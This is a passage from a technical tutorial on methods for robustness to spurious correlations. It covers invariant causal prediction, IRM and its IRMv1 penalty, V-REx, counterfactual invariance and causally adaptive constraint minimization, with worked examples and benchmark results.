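Finally, the tests may reject every subset because the assumption is false. This happens in the last column of the table, where the noise in severity itself changes, and hidden confounders and nonlinear relations can have the same effect. An empty answer is then appropriate, since no subset fits the model. When the assumption is false, the tests can also accept a wrong subset, but Peters and colleagues prove that, under some further conditions, the output still contains only direct or indirect causes of $Y$.

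Each new environment can only add to the causes that ICP can identify, as long as the assumption holds in all environments. In a linear model with normally distributed noise, ICP can identify all the direct causes if, for each predictor, there is one experiment that fixes it at a value other than its usual mean.

In Peters and colleagues' simulations across 100 settings, ICP kept the rate of false discoveries at or below the intended 5%, while the rates of the other methods reached 40% or more. But because of this caution, ICP was the best method for recovering the exact set of causes in only 23 settings, while a method that exploits non-normal noise was the best in 54.

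They also tested ICP on real experiments that measured the activity of 6,170 yeast genes in 160 ordinary samples and 1,479 strains that each lacked one gene. ICP predicted eight cause-and-effect pairs that they could check using held-out data on the effect of deleting the supposed cause. Six of the eight were correct, whereas random guessing would be correct 9.2% of the time. No competing method had more than two correct among its top eight. This is good evidence that invariance can find real causes, although the sample is small and the result depends on the settings. With a looser requirement for model fit, ICP selected 21 pairs, of which nine were correct.

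### From subsets to representations

ICP is impractical for images. The number of subsets doubles with each added variable, and pixels are the wrong variables to test anyway. Invariant risk minimization (IRM), the training method of Arjovsky and colleagues, therefore replaces the search over subsets with a search over representations. A representation $\Phi$ is a function that turns an input into features, and a classifier $w$ turns the features into a prediction. (They use the word "classifier" for regression too.) IRM minimizes the total loss

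$$\sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} R^e(w \circ \Phi)$$

over $\Phi$ and $w$, under the constraint that

$$R^e(w \circ \Phi) = \min_{v} R^e(v \circ \Phi) \quad \text{in every training environment } e.$$

Here $\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}$ is the set of training environments, $R^e$ is again the expected loss in environment $e$, $w \circ \Phi$ means applying $\Phi$ and then $w$, and $v$ ranges over all possible classifiers. The problem has two levels because the constraint contains a separate minimization problem for each environment. For a given representation, $w$ must do as well in each environment as the best classifier fit to that environment alone. Among the pairs of $\Phi$ and $w$ that meet this condition, IRM selects the one with the lowest total loss.

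In the cow and camel example, suppose that both animals are equally common. Suppose also that 80% of cows stand on grass and 80% of camels on sand in one country, and that both figures are 90% in the other. A picture with a green background then shows a cow with probability 0.8 in the first country and 0.9 in the second. If $\Phi$ extracts only the background, no single $w$ gives the best probabilities for both countries, so this representation violates the constraint. But if the loss counted only wrong answers, "green means cow" would be the best rule in both countries, and the background would satisfy the constraint.

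With squared error or cross-entropy (the usual loss for predicted probabilities), the best prediction from a set of features is the mean of $Y$ given those features. The constraint then requires this conditional mean to be the same in all training environments. For cross-entropy and an unrestricted $w$, Lopez-Paz states it as a conditional independence,

$$Y \perp E \mid \Phi(X),$$

where $E$ now stands for the environment an example comes from. Once we know the features, learning which country a picture was taken in does not help us predict the label.

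A representation that maps every input to the same value can also satisfy the constraint if the average of $Y$ is the same in every environment. Such a representation is useless for prediction, so the objective includes the total loss to exclude it.

### The example with two inputs

In the toxin model, severity is exposure plus noise, and the instrument's reading is severity plus noise. Exposure and the noise in severity each have variance $e^2$. The instrument's noise stays normal with mean 0 and variance 1.

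Once we know the exposure $X_1$, only the noise in $Y$ remains to be predicted. The difference $X_2 - X_1$ equals that noise, with variance $e^2$, plus the instrument's noise, with variance 1. The best estimate of the noise in $Y$ is therefore a fraction $e^2/(e^2+1)$ of the difference, which gives

$$\hat{Y} = \frac{1}{e^2+1}\,X_1 + \frac{e^2}{e^2+1}\,X_2.$$

The weights are (0.5, 0.5) when $e^2 = 1$ and (0.1, 0.9) when $e^2 = 9$. A regression on $X_1$ alone always gives a weight of 1.

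ICP finds nothing here because the noise in $Y$ differs between environments, so the tests reject every subset, including the correct one. IRM with squared error accepts $X_1$ because it compares only the mean of $Y$ given the features, and that mean equals $X_1$ in every environment. The full independence condition still fails, because the spread of $Y$ around its mean depends on $e$. Arjovsky and colleagues ran simulations with larger models of this type, some with constant and some with varying noise in $Y$. IRM estimated the weights more accurately than ICP and ordinary training (ERM) in all eight setups, and ICP tended to reject most of the true causes.

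The table compares the invariant rule, $\hat{Y} = X_1$, with the rule fitted to both inputs at $e^2 = 1$, by the variance of their errors under new conditions.

| New conditions | Both inputs, weights (0.5, 0.5) | $X_1$ alone |
|---|---|---|
| $e^2 = 0.1$ | 0.275 | 0.1 |
| $e^2 = 1$ (no change) | 0.5 | 1 |
| $e^2 = 9$ | 2.5 | 9 |
| $e^2 = 1$, but $X_2 := -Y + \mathcal{N}(0,1)$ | 3.5 | 1 |

If the instrument starts to give reversed readings, the two-input rule does much worse than the causal rule. If only $e$ changes, the two-input rule has an error variance of $(e^2 + 1)/4$ and the causal rule has one of $e^2$. The two-input rule is therefore more accurate whenever $e^2$ exceeds 1/3, even though its weights are no longer the best ones. At $e^2 = 9$, for example, its error variance is 2.5, compared with 9 for the causal rule. Refitting its weights would reduce the 2.5 to 0.9.

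So varying weights on $X_1$ and $X_2$ between environments are not enough reason to discard $X_2$. If future environments will differ only in $e$, discarding $X_2$ reduces the error by less than 0.25 when $e$ is small, and increases it without limit as $e$ grows. The case for invariance depends on expecting changes in how the reading is produced. These need not be as drastic as a reversal. At $e^2 = 1$, the causal rule does better once the instrument's response to severity falls below about 38% of its strength in training. The causal rule wins under Arjovsky and colleagues' worst-case standard, but if the instrument worked in every training environment, the training data cannot be used to tell whether that standard suits a given problem.

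### The IRMv1 penalty

The two-level problem is hard to solve with a neural network, because it requires finding the best classifier in each environment for every candidate $\Phi$. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replace the constraint with a penalty that training can reduce step by step.

The distance between $w$ and the best classifier in each environment is a poor penalty. Suppose the features are $X_1$ and $cX_2$, where $c$ is a small number. At $e^2 = 1$, the best weight on the second feature is $0.5/c$, which is 5 for $c = 0.1$ and 50 for $c = 0.01$. The invariant classifier gives this feature no weight, so its distance from the best classifier grows without limit as $c$ approaches zero and drops to zero only when $c$ is exactly zero. Gradual training would therefore move away from the right answer, $c = 0$.

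They use the slope of the loss instead. If a classifier is the best one for an environment, changing it slightly does not lower the loss, so the gradient is zero there. They also fix the classifier at the number 1, since $\Phi$ can absorb any rescaling. The result is IRMv1:

$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} \Big[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \, \big\| \nabla_{w|w=1.0}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \big\|^2 \Big].$$

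$\Phi$ is now the whole model and outputs the prediction. The "dummy" classifier $w$ is a single number that multiplies this output, and training never changes it. The symbol $\nabla_{w|w=1.0}$ is the derivative with respect to $w$ at $w = 1$. It shows whether the loss in environment $e$ would fall if all predictions were scaled slightly up or down. The number $\lambda \geq 0$ sets the penalty's weight relative to the ordinary loss, and $\lambda = 0$ gives ordinary training on the summed loss.

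For squared error, the derivative is $-2\,\mathbb{E}[(Y - \Phi)\Phi]$, which we can work out by hand for two training environments with $e^2 = 1$ and $e^2 = 9$.

| Rule | Error at $e^2 = 1$ | Error at $e^2 = 9$ | Squared gradient in each environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM: $\frac{1}{6}X_1 + \frac{5}{6}X_2$ | 0.72 | 0.94 | 1.23 |
| $X_1$ | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| $X_2$ | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Always 0 | 2 | 18 | 0 |

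The IRMv1 objective is $1.67 + 2.47\lambda$ for the ERM rule and 10 for the causal rule, $\hat{Y} = X_1$, so the causal rule has the lower objective only if $\lambda$ is above about 3.4. Arjovsky and colleagues' sample code for this kind of problem weights the penalty 100,000 times as heavily as the error.

Two environments are enough here. For a general rule $aX_1 + bX_2$,

$$\mathbb{E}[(Y-\Phi)\Phi] = \big[(a+b)(1-a-b) + b(1-b)\big]\,e^2 - b^2.$$

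This is a straight line in $e^2$, so it can be zero at two different values only if it is zero everywhere. That requires $b = 0$ and either $a = 0$ or $a = 1$, so the only rules with no penalty are "always 0" and $X_1$, and $X_1$ has the lower loss. With one environment, many other rules would have no penalty, including the one that ERM finds.

Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, for linear models, invariance across training environments extends to all environments if there are enough training environments and they differ sufficiently. The number the theorem requires can grow with the number of inputs, and they have no such theorem for nonlinear models. They also acknowledge that IRMv1 is a weaker test than the original constraint. A neural network can have zero penalty because rescaling its output would not help, even though a more complicated correction would, so it may still rely on unstable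 features. IRMv1 is still the usual practical form of IRM, and Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) use it to train text classifiers in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*.

### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues first showed IRM working on images with Colored MNIST, a task they built from the MNIST handwritten digits in four steps.

1. Give each image a preliminary label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
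2. Flip this label with probability 0.25 to get the final label.
3. Copy the final label to get a colour code, and flip the code with probability 0.2 in the first training environment, 0.1 in the second and 0.9 in the test environment.
4. Colour the image red if the code is 1 and green if it is 0.

A classifier that reads every digit correctly is thus right 75% of the time in every environment. A rule based on colour is right 80% and 90% of the time in the two training environments but 10% of the time in the test environment. The label noise in step 2 is essential because without it, shape would predict the label perfectly, and ERM could reach zero error in every environment by using shape alone.

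| Model | Accuracy in training environments (%) | Accuracy in test environment (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| IRM | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| ERM on grey images | 73.5 | 73.0 |
| Best possible without colour | 75 | 75 |

This result was striking in 2019 because IRM had learned to ignore most of the colour signal without being given colour as the shortcut, and it came within about six points of a model trained without colour. It is much weaker as evidence about real data, because the reversal in the test is exactly the change that IRM is designed for, and both the shortcut and the split into environments are artificial. The way researchers chose the settings is also a problem. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020), which reuses IRM's original settings, notes that results in its own comparison on this task came from tuning on the test set. Such results show that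 a suitable penalty can remove a model's reliance on colour, but not that researchers would have found that penalty without test images. Lopez-Paz, one of IRM's inventors, wrote in 2026 that the evidence that IRM was better than ERM had been limited.

### Penalizing differences in loss

Risk extrapolation is a simpler variant of the same idea. It compares how well one model does in each environment, not which classifier would be best there. Its most practical form, V-REx, minimizes

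$$\sum_{e=1}^{m} R_e(\theta) + \beta\,\mathrm{Var}\big(\{R_1(\theta), \dots, R_m(\theta)\}\big),$$

where $\theta$ are the model's parameters, $R_e(\theta)$ is its loss in environment $e$, $m$ is the number of training environments and $\beta \geq 0$ is the weight on the variance of the losses. On Colored MNIST, a rule based on colour has different error rates in the two training environments (20% and 10%), while a rule based on shape has the same rate in both (25%). A large $\beta$ therefore favours shape, although this raises the error in both environments. V-REx reached 68.7% in the test environment, slightly more than IRM, and it did clearly better than IRM on versions of the task in which the mix of digits or colours also differed between environments.

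V-REx has its own weak point, which the model of exposure and severity brings out. The error variance of a rule $aX_1 + bX_2$ is

$$\big[(1-a-b)^2 + (1-b)^2\big]\,e^2 + b^2.$$

It is the same for every $e$ only if $a = 0$ and $b = 1$. With a large enough $\beta$, V-REx would choose the rule $\hat{Y} = X_2$, which uses the instrument reading and ignores the cause. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* proves that equal losses can identify the causal rule, but only if $Y$ is equally predictable from its causes in every environment. It also reports that V-REx does poorly in simulations where the noise in $Y$ varies between environments. The noise can easily vary in real data too. If one hospital's diagnoses are less reliable than another's, even a perfect model of the disease will have a higher loss at that hospital, and V-REx will penalize the model for the difference.

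## Why the remedy depends on how the shortcut arose

IRM and V-REx impose the same kind of condition on every dataset, regardless of what produced the spurious correlation. Kaur and colleagues argue that no single condition can be right for all datasets. Their argument is the main theoretical support for modelling how the data were generated before choosing a remedy. It extends a result that Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) proved for a single attribute in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*.

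### The case of one attribute

Veitch and colleagues start from a common test of text classifiers. A tester changes a detail that should not matter, for instance "tasty Mexican food" to "tasty Indian food", and checks whether the predicted sentiment changes. Let $Z$ be the attribute (here the cuisine) and $X(z)$ the text as it would have been if the attribute had the value $z$ and all else had stayed the same. A predictor $f$ is counterfactually invariant if changing the attribute alone never changes its output:

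$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad \text{for all values } z \text{ and } z'.$$

Real data contain only one version of each text, so nobody can check this equation directly. But every counterfactually invariant predictor also satisfies an independence condition that one can check in ordinary data, if the data include the attribute. The causal graph determines which condition applies.

Suppose a model predicts whether readers will vote a product review helpful. Readers vote in response to the text $X$, so the text causes the label. People who review books may be more upbeat than people who review clothes, and book buyers may also vote more generously. Product type then confounds sentiment $Z$ and helpfulness. In this case, the output of an invariant predictor must be independent of sentiment, $f(X) \perp Z$.

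A model that predicts a film reviewer's star rating needs a different condition. The reviewer writes the text to explain the rating, so the label causes the text. If the attribute is the film's genre, the model's output must be independent of genre among reviews with the same rating, $f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$.

Unlike IRM, this approach needs data from only one environment, but someone has to record the attribute for every training example. It can also discard useful information. For example, an enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer, more detailed review, which readers find more helpful. An invariant predictor cannot use whatever detail comes from enthusiasm, even if it improves prediction in every environment.

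Veitch and colleagues trained BERT on Amazon reviews with a penalty for violating one condition or the other. In one test, they altered the words "the" and "a" so that their spelling spuriously correlated with the review score. Switching the spelling changed 1.4% of predictions under the penalty that matched the causal graph and at least 2.8% under the other penalty, which also reduced accuracy when it was strong. In a test with unaltered reviews, the label was the product category and the attribute was sentiment. The mismatched penalty made models more sensitive to sentiment words than they were without any penalty.

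### Four relations between attribute and label

Kaur and colleagues allow for several attributes at once and for data from several environments. In their graph, unobserved features $X_c$ cause the label, and these features and the attribute $A$ together produce the input:

$$Y \leftarrow X_c \to X \leftarrow A.$$

In a picture of a bird, $X_c$ could be the bird's shape and $A$ the background. The graph does not specify how $A$ and $Y$ are linked, and the paper distinguishes four possibilities.

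- Independent: the attribute has no link to the label. The year in which a satellite took a picture, for example, is unrelated to how people use the land in it.
- Causal: the label affects the attribute. The makers of a dataset may choose a background to go with each type of bird.
- Confounded: the attribute and the label have a common cause $C$, as product type is for sentiment and helpfulness.
- Selected: the attribute and the label both affect whether an example enters the dataset. Suppose a film database includes only films with at least 100 reviews. If most romantic comedies have that many but only excellent horror films do, genre and rating will correlate in the database.

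In each case, d-separation shows how the causal features relate to the attribute. The path $X_c \to X \leftarrow A$ is always present, but the collider $X$ blocks it. Every case except the independent one also has a second path, through the label.

| Relation | Second path | $X_c \perp A$ | $X_c \perp A \mid Y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | none | holds | holds |
| Causal | $X_c \to Y \to A$ | fails | holds |
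| Confounded | $X_c \to Y \leftarrow C \to A$ | holds | fails |
| Selected | $X_c \to Y \to S \leftarrow A$ | fails | holds |

In Colored MNIST, the relation between label and colour is causal, because the colour copies the final label with some errors. In the first training environment, the label matches the digit's shape in 75% of images and the colour matches the label in 80%. So 65% of the digits 5 to 9 are red ($0.75 \times 0.8 + 0.25 \times 0.2$), compared with 35% of the digits 0 to 4. Shape and colour are therefore correlated, but conditioning on the label removes the correlation, because 80% of images with the label 1 are red whichever digit they show.

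In the selected case, $S$ indicates inclusion in the dataset. Because the dataset contains only selected examples, using it conditions on the collider $S$, which opens the path. Also conditioning on the label closes the path again.

In the confounded case, the label is a collider, so conditioning on it creates a correlation. Suppose half of all reviews are detailed and, independently, half are about books. Readers mark a review helpful if it is detailed or about a book. All book reviews are positive and all others are negative. Detail and sentiment are independent across all reviews, but among helpful reviews, one without detail is always positive, while a detailed one is positive only half the time. The same pattern appears in the coin tosses with at least one head.

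A model that uses only detail thus violates the condition $X_c \perp A \mid Y$. A model that predicts "helpful" whenever a review is detailed or positive satisfies it, because its output always equals the label in the training data. If book reviews turn negative and all others positive, this second model will be wrong half the time, and the model that uses only detail will be wrong a quarter of the time. Enforcing the wrong condition here would therefore exclude the better model and allow the one that relies on the shortcut.

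All of this assumes that the causal features have the same distribution in every environment. If their distribution varies, for instance because each environment contains different objects, the conditions hold only within an environment, so one must also condition on $E$.

### The two theorems

The first theorem concerns predictors with equal risk, meaning the same expected loss in every distribution of a family $\mathcal{P}$. The family contains the distributions that one gets by changing $P(A \mid Y)$ while $P(Y \mid X_c)$ stays fixed. Kaur and colleagues state that a predictor $g$ with equal risk must satisfy every independence condition that the causal features satisfy. For a causal relation, this means

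$$R_P(g) = R_{P'}(g) \ \text{ for all } P, P' \in \mathcal{P} \quad \Longrightarrow \quad g(X) \perp A \mid Y.$$

The proof assumes that $g$ violates such a condition. Any function of $X_c$ alone would satisfy it, so $g$ must also depend on the attribute. If two distributions differ only in how the attribute relates to the label, so that it predicts the label well in one and poorly in the other, the loss of $g$ should differ between them.

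The last step does not hold in general, because the differences can cancel out. Suppose a Colored MNIST model uses shape only when the image is red. For a red image, it gives a probability of about 0.92 to the label that matches the shape, and for a green image it gives 0.5 to each label. If both labels are equally common, its average cross-entropy is 0.69 for every combination of colour and label. Its risk therefore stays the same however colour relates to the label, even though its outputs depend on colour.

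This is a poor model, since shape alone gives a loss of 0.56. The theorem does hold for the best predictor with equal risk. The family $\mathcal{P}$ includes a distribution in which colour is unrelated to everything else. Under that distribution, no model has a lower loss than one that predicts from shape alone, and any model with the same loss must make the same predictions. The practical advice therefore holds despite the gap in the proof.

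According to the second theorem, no single independence condition among $X_c$, $A$ and $Y$ holds for all four relations. For one attribute, this follows from the table above, because independence from the attribute fails for causal and selected relations, and independence given the label fails for confounded ones. So if a method always imposes the same condition, some kind of dataset will require a different one.

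The theorem depends on the arrow from $X_c$ to $Y$. In an appendix, Kaur and colleagues reverse it, so that the label causes the features, as when a reviewer writes a text to explain a rating. The path in the confounded case becomes $X_c \leftarrow Y \leftarrow C \to A$. The label is no longer a collider on this path, and independence given the label is the correct constraint for all four relations. MNLI is a task of this kind, because annotators wrote sentences to fit an assigned label. For such tasks, knowing that the label came first is enough to choose the constraint.

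The selected relation also fits the theory less well than the others. If the label influences which examples enter a dataset, selection will usually change $P(Y \mid X_c)$, which the theory assumes is fixed. Kaur and colleagues note that their assumption then holds only if the causal features completely determine the label or the label noise is unrelated to the selection.

### Causally adaptive constraint minimization

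Kaur and colleagues built a training method on these results, causally adaptive constraint minimization (CACM), which has two phases.

1. Derive the conditions. The user states which of the four relations each attribute has with the label, and the method looks up the matching condition. If the data do not fit the standard graph, the user supplies a full causal graph. The method then checks whether each observed variable is d-separated from $X_c$, first on its own and then given subsets of the other variables.
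2. Train with a penalty. The method minimizes the ordinary loss plus a penalty for violating the conditions,

$$\ell\big(g_1(\phi(x)), y\big) + \sum_{A} \lambda_A \, \text{Penalty}_A,$$

where $\phi$ is the representation, $g_1$ the classifier and $\lambda_A$ the weight of the penalty for attribute $A$.

For a causal attribute with values $a_1, a_2, \dots$, the penalty is

$$\sum_{e}\sum_{y}\sum_{i<j} \text{MMD}\big(P(\phi(x) \mid a_i, y, e),\; P(\phi(x) \mid a_j, y, e)\big).$$

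MMD (maximum mean discrepancy) measures how far apart two distributions are and can be estimated from samples. With bird type as the label and background as the attribute, this penalty compares waterbirds on water with waterbirds on land, and landbirds on water with landbirds on land. It never compares a waterbird with a landbird, so the model can still tell them apart. For a confounded attribute, the sum over labels drops out, and the penalty compares all pictures with one background to all pictures with the other. In their experiments, Kaur and colleagues applied the penalty to the model's final scores instead of $\phi$ because this gave better accuracy.

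### Results on images

The tests of CACM used three sets of images. One was Colored MNIST, along with new versions of it in which the digits' rotation changed between environments. Another was small NORB, which contains photographs of toys in five categories. The lighting matched the category in 90% and 95% of the images in the two training environments, but was unrelated to it in the test.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made the third set, Waterbirds, for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land, so only 56 of the 4,795 pictures show a waterbird on land. In the test set, each type of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds. The usual measure is accuracy in the worst of the four groups of bird and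 background. Sagawa and colleagues trained an ERM model that averaged 97.0% accuracy when the groups were weighted by their shares of the training data, but its accuracy in the worst group was only 63.7%.

Kaur and colleagues compared CACM with 15 other methods, including ERM and IRM. The table gives their results as percentages, with worst-group accuracy for Waterbirds and test-environment accuracy for the other datasets.

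| Dataset and changing attribute | Relation to label | ERM | IRM | Best of the 15 | CACM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, colour | causal | 30.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 70.4 |
| MNIST, rotation | independent | 61.9 | 61.2 | 62.5 | 62.4 |
| MNIST, colour and rotation | both | 25.2 | 39.6 | 49.3 | 54.1 |
| Small NORB, lighting | causal | 65.5 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 85.4 |
| Small NORB, camera angle | independent | 78.6 | 75.7 | 80.4 | 80.5 |
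| Small NORB, lighting and angle | both | 64.0 | 61.7 | 64.2 | 69.6 |
| Waterbirds, background | causal | 66.0 | 61.2 | 78.5 | 84.5 |
| Waterbirds, background and weather | both | 37.0 | 37.7 | 64.7 | 70.5 |

CACM had a clear advantage wherever an attribute was causally related to the label, but almost none where the only changing attribute was independent of the label.

The best evidence for the theory is a comparison on small NORB in which only the independence condition changed. The right condition, independence from lighting given both the category and the environment, gave 85.4% accuracy. Accuracy was 79.7% when conditioning on the category alone, 76.2% on the environment alone, and 72.7% without conditioning. Conditioning on the environment mattered because the environments contained different toys. On Colored MNIST, where the digits came from the same distribution in every environment,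 conditioning on the environment raised accuracy only from 69.7% to 70.4%.

The comparison with other methods is less informative, because on MNIST and small NORB only CACM received labels for the colour or lighting of each training image. A user who knows that colour is the shortcut could turn the images grey, which brought ordinary training close to the best possible accuracy in Arjovsky and colleagues' experiment. IRM also did much better in that experiment without colour labels, so its 50.0% here partly reflects a different search for settings. Shape predicts the label equally well in every environment, so it satisfies IRM's condition too, and the low score doesn't show that the condition is wrong for this dataset.

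Kaur and colleagues made a fairer comparison on a synthetic task with a causal attribute by grouping the training data by that attribute for every method other than CACM. The best of these methods reached 75.0% with this grouping and 79.9% without it, while CACM reached 89.3%.

On Waterbirds, methods without a causal graph had already done better. Sagawa and colleagues reached 88.0% by sampling the four groups equally often, and 91.4% with group DRO (distributionally robust optimization), which minimizes the worst group's loss and needs strong regularization to work well. Kaur and colleagues got only 70.4% when they ran group DRO themselves, so their table understates what it can do. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) lists 91.6% for group DRO and 92.3% for DFR, which retrains a network's last layer on balanced groups.

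These methods require group labels, but the user doesn't have to say how the background came to correlate with the bird. This seems to undercut the claim that the remedy depends on how a shortcut arose. However, balancing the groups has a causal assumption built into it. If all groups are equally common and a model can see both $X_c$ and $A$, the best prediction is

$$P_{\text{balanced}}(y \mid x_c, a) \propto P(x_c \mid a, y).$$

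When $X_c \perp A \mid Y$, the right-hand side does not depend on $a$, so using the attribute does not improve the model's predictions. Waterbirds meets this condition because its backgrounds were assigned by label alone. Under a confounded relation, the right-hand side still depends on $a$, so the shortcut would help predict the label even when the model is trained on balanced groups, a weakness that Waterbirds cannot reveal.

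Kaur and colleagues tested confounded and selected relations only on synthetic data with two input variables, not on images. The condition that matched the graph again did best. Veitch and colleagues tested a confounded relation on real text by predicting the helpfulness of reviews, but they created the confounding themselves by requiring different numbers of helpful votes for positive and negative reviews.

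All the accuracies in the table may also be higher than a user could expect in practice. Kaur and colleagues used validation data from the test distribution to choose every method's settings and, on Waterbirds, to decide when to stop training. Someone preparing a model for an unknown hospital or country has no such data.

### Finding the right relation

CACM works only if the user specifies the relation correctly, which can be hard even for experts. In one satellite image dataset, some regions are over-represented for certain types of land use because data are easier to collect there. Kaur and colleagues classify region as a confounded attribute, reasoning that nobody chose the images by their labels. But favouring certain pairs of region and land use during collection looks much like selection, which would require the other condition.

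*Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (Behnam and Wang, 2026) tries to learn the structure from the data instead. It considers three causal structures, which only partly correspond to the four relations, and assigns each a condition on the model's features. During training, the method measures how far the features violate each condition and puts the most weight on the condition violated least. In simulations with 5,000 examples, it identified the true structure in at least 95% of runs. On five partly synthetic datasets based on published causal networks, it did so in 75% to 95% of runs. It was reliable with three or more training environments but unstable with two.

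The method had more trouble with real images. On PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, a statistical test rejected all three conditions, so the method could only pick the closest one. In 92% of runs on Colored MNIST, it picked the structure that Behnam and Wang consider correct. Yet its test accuracy was 45.2%, even though they chose the penalty's weight by test accuracy. That is better than ERM's 27.2% but below the 50% that random guessing would give. CIRCE, an older method that always imposes the condition for that structure, reached only 10.3%, so choosing the correct condition helps little if training fails to enforce it.

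A model that fully satisfies the right condition may still rely on the wrong features. The conditions cover only recorded attributes, so CACM cannot remove the influence of any others. The conditions also apply to distributions rather than individual examples, as Veitch and colleagues point out. Suppose that moving a bird from water to land made a model more confident about some waterbirds and less confident about others, but left the overall distribution of its scores unchanged. The penalty would be zero, even though the background affected the model's score for every one of those birds.

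## When invariance identifies the right features, and when it cannot

Kaur and colleagues' method works only if someone has recorded the attribute. IRM requires only a record of which environment each example came from. Whether that is enough depends on how many environments there are, how they differ, whether the model is linear, and whether the penalty used in practice enforces the constraint it replaces.

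### Counting environments

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, found how many environments IRM needs in a simple model of the data. Each example has a label $y$ of 1 or −1, some invariant features $z_c$, and $d_e$ spurious features $z_e$. Both kinds are normally distributed around a mean whose sign depends on the label:

$$z_c \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu_c,\ \sigma_c^2 I), \qquad z_e \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu_e,\ \sigma_e^2 I).$$

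The values of $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c$ are the same in every environment, while $\mu_e$ and $\sigma_e$ vary. The learner observes only a mixture of these features, with unlimited data from $E$ environments. If the mixing and the representation are both linear, IRM finds the best invariant predictor when $E > d_e$, apart from degenerate cases. When $E \leq d_e$ and the spurious means are linearly independent, IRM's best solution uses spurious features.

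A combination of spurious features can be invariant even when none of them is, because their changes can cancel out. Suppose pictures of cows and camels have two such features, the greenness and the brightness of the background, each with independent noise of variance 1. In one country their means are 2 and 1 for cows and −2 and −1 for camels. In another they are 1 and 2 for cows and −1 and −2 for camels. Neither feature relates to the label in the same way in both countries, but their sum does, with a mean of 3 for cows and −3 for camels and a variance of 2 in both countries.

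IRM's constraint therefore permits the sum, and IRM uses it because it lowers the loss. Suppose the animal's shape is a single invariant feature with mean 1 for one animal, mean −1 for the other, and variance 1 for each. If both animals are equally common, the best rule IRM permits misclassifies about 1% of pictures in both countries, compared with 16% for shape alone. In a country where both background relations are reversed, the same rule misclassifies about 93%. A third training country would rule out the sum if the two means for cows did not add up to 3 there.

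In general, each environment adds one equation that a combination of spurious features must satisfy. There are $d_e + 1$ unknowns (the weights and the common value they must produce), so a nonzero solution exists until $E$ exceeds $d_e$. Colored MNIST has one spurious dimension and two environments, so it has enough environments by this count. A collection of photographs could easily have hundreds of spurious dimensions, but few datasets have hundreds of environments.

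### Nonlinear predictors that are invariant only near the training data

With a nonlinear representation, even many environments may not be enough to identify the invariant features. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove this by constructing a predictor. They draw a ball around the centre of each cluster of training data in the space of spurious features. Inside the balls, the representation outputs only the invariant features. Everywhere else, it outputs all the features, and the classifier on top is the one ERM would choose.

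In high dimensions, nearly all points of a normal distribution lie at about the same distance from its centre, so the balls can contain almost all the training data. With 200 spurious dimensions and noise of variance 1, that distance is about 14. If the balls have radius 20, the theorem's bound implies that fewer than one training example in 70 billion falls outside them. The IRM penalty is then close to zero, because the predictor matches the best invariant one on practically every training example.

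In a new environment whose centre is far enough from all the balls, almost every example falls outside them, and the predictor acts like the ERM classifier. If that classifier was reasonably predictive in every training environment and the spurious correlations reverse strongly enough, the predictor's error rate can exceed 97%.

The theorem shows that such a predictor exists, but does not show that training would find it. A real network may not switch so abruptly between two modes. Still, a low loss and a low penalty cannot rule the predictor out, so by themselves they do not guarantee good performance on data far from the training environments.

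### What the IRMv1 penalty lets through

IRMv1, the practical form of IRM, has a further weakness that appears even with two binary features and unlimited data. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, reduced Colored MNIST to a label $Y$, a shape $X_1$ and a colour $X_2$, each equal to 1 or −1. Shape disagrees with the label with probability $\alpha$ in every environment. Colour disagrees with probability $\beta_e$, which varies. For squared error, a rule $w_1X_1 + w_2X_2$ has no penalty in environment $e$ if

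$$w_1^2 + w_2^2 + 2ab_e w_1w_2 = aw_1 + b_ew_2, \qquad a = 1-2\alpha,\quad b_e = 1-2\beta_e.$$

Subtracting this equation for one environment from the same equation for another leaves $2aw_1w_2 = w_2$. One solution is $w_2 = 0$, which gives either the rule based on shape alone ($w_1 = a$) or the useless rule that always predicts 0. The other is

$$w_1 = \frac{1}{2a}, \qquad w_2 = \pm\sqrt{\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{4a^2}},$$

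which uses colour. It exists when $\alpha$ is below about 0.146 or above about 0.854. In the original Colored MNIST, $\alpha$ is 0.25, so the benchmark that introduced IRM could not reveal the problem.

Kamath and colleagues' example has $\alpha = 0.1$ and two training environments, with $\beta_e = 0.2$ and $0.25$. In the test environment $\beta_e = 0.9$, so colour usually disagrees with the label. The loss in the table is half the mean squared error.

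| Rule | Weights on shape and colour | Loss at $\beta_e = 0.2$ | Loss at $\beta_e = 0.25$ | Loss at $\beta_e = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.69 and 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| IRM with the full constraint | 0.80 and 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1 with an unlimited penalty weight | 0.63 and 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

(The paper prints 0.28 for ERM's loss in the test environment, but the predictor it lists gives 0.30.)

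IRMv1 relies on colour more than ERM does, and its test loss is the highest of the three. The penalty on its rule is zero because two errors cancel. When shape and colour are both 1, the average label is 0.95 in one training environment and 0.93 in the other, and the rule predicts 0.96. When shape is 1 and colour is −1, the averages are 0.38 and 0.50, and the rule predicts 0.29. Scaling all predictions up would reduce the second error but increase the first. The full constraint excludes this rule because a classifier that could adjust outputs separately would adjust them differently in each environment.

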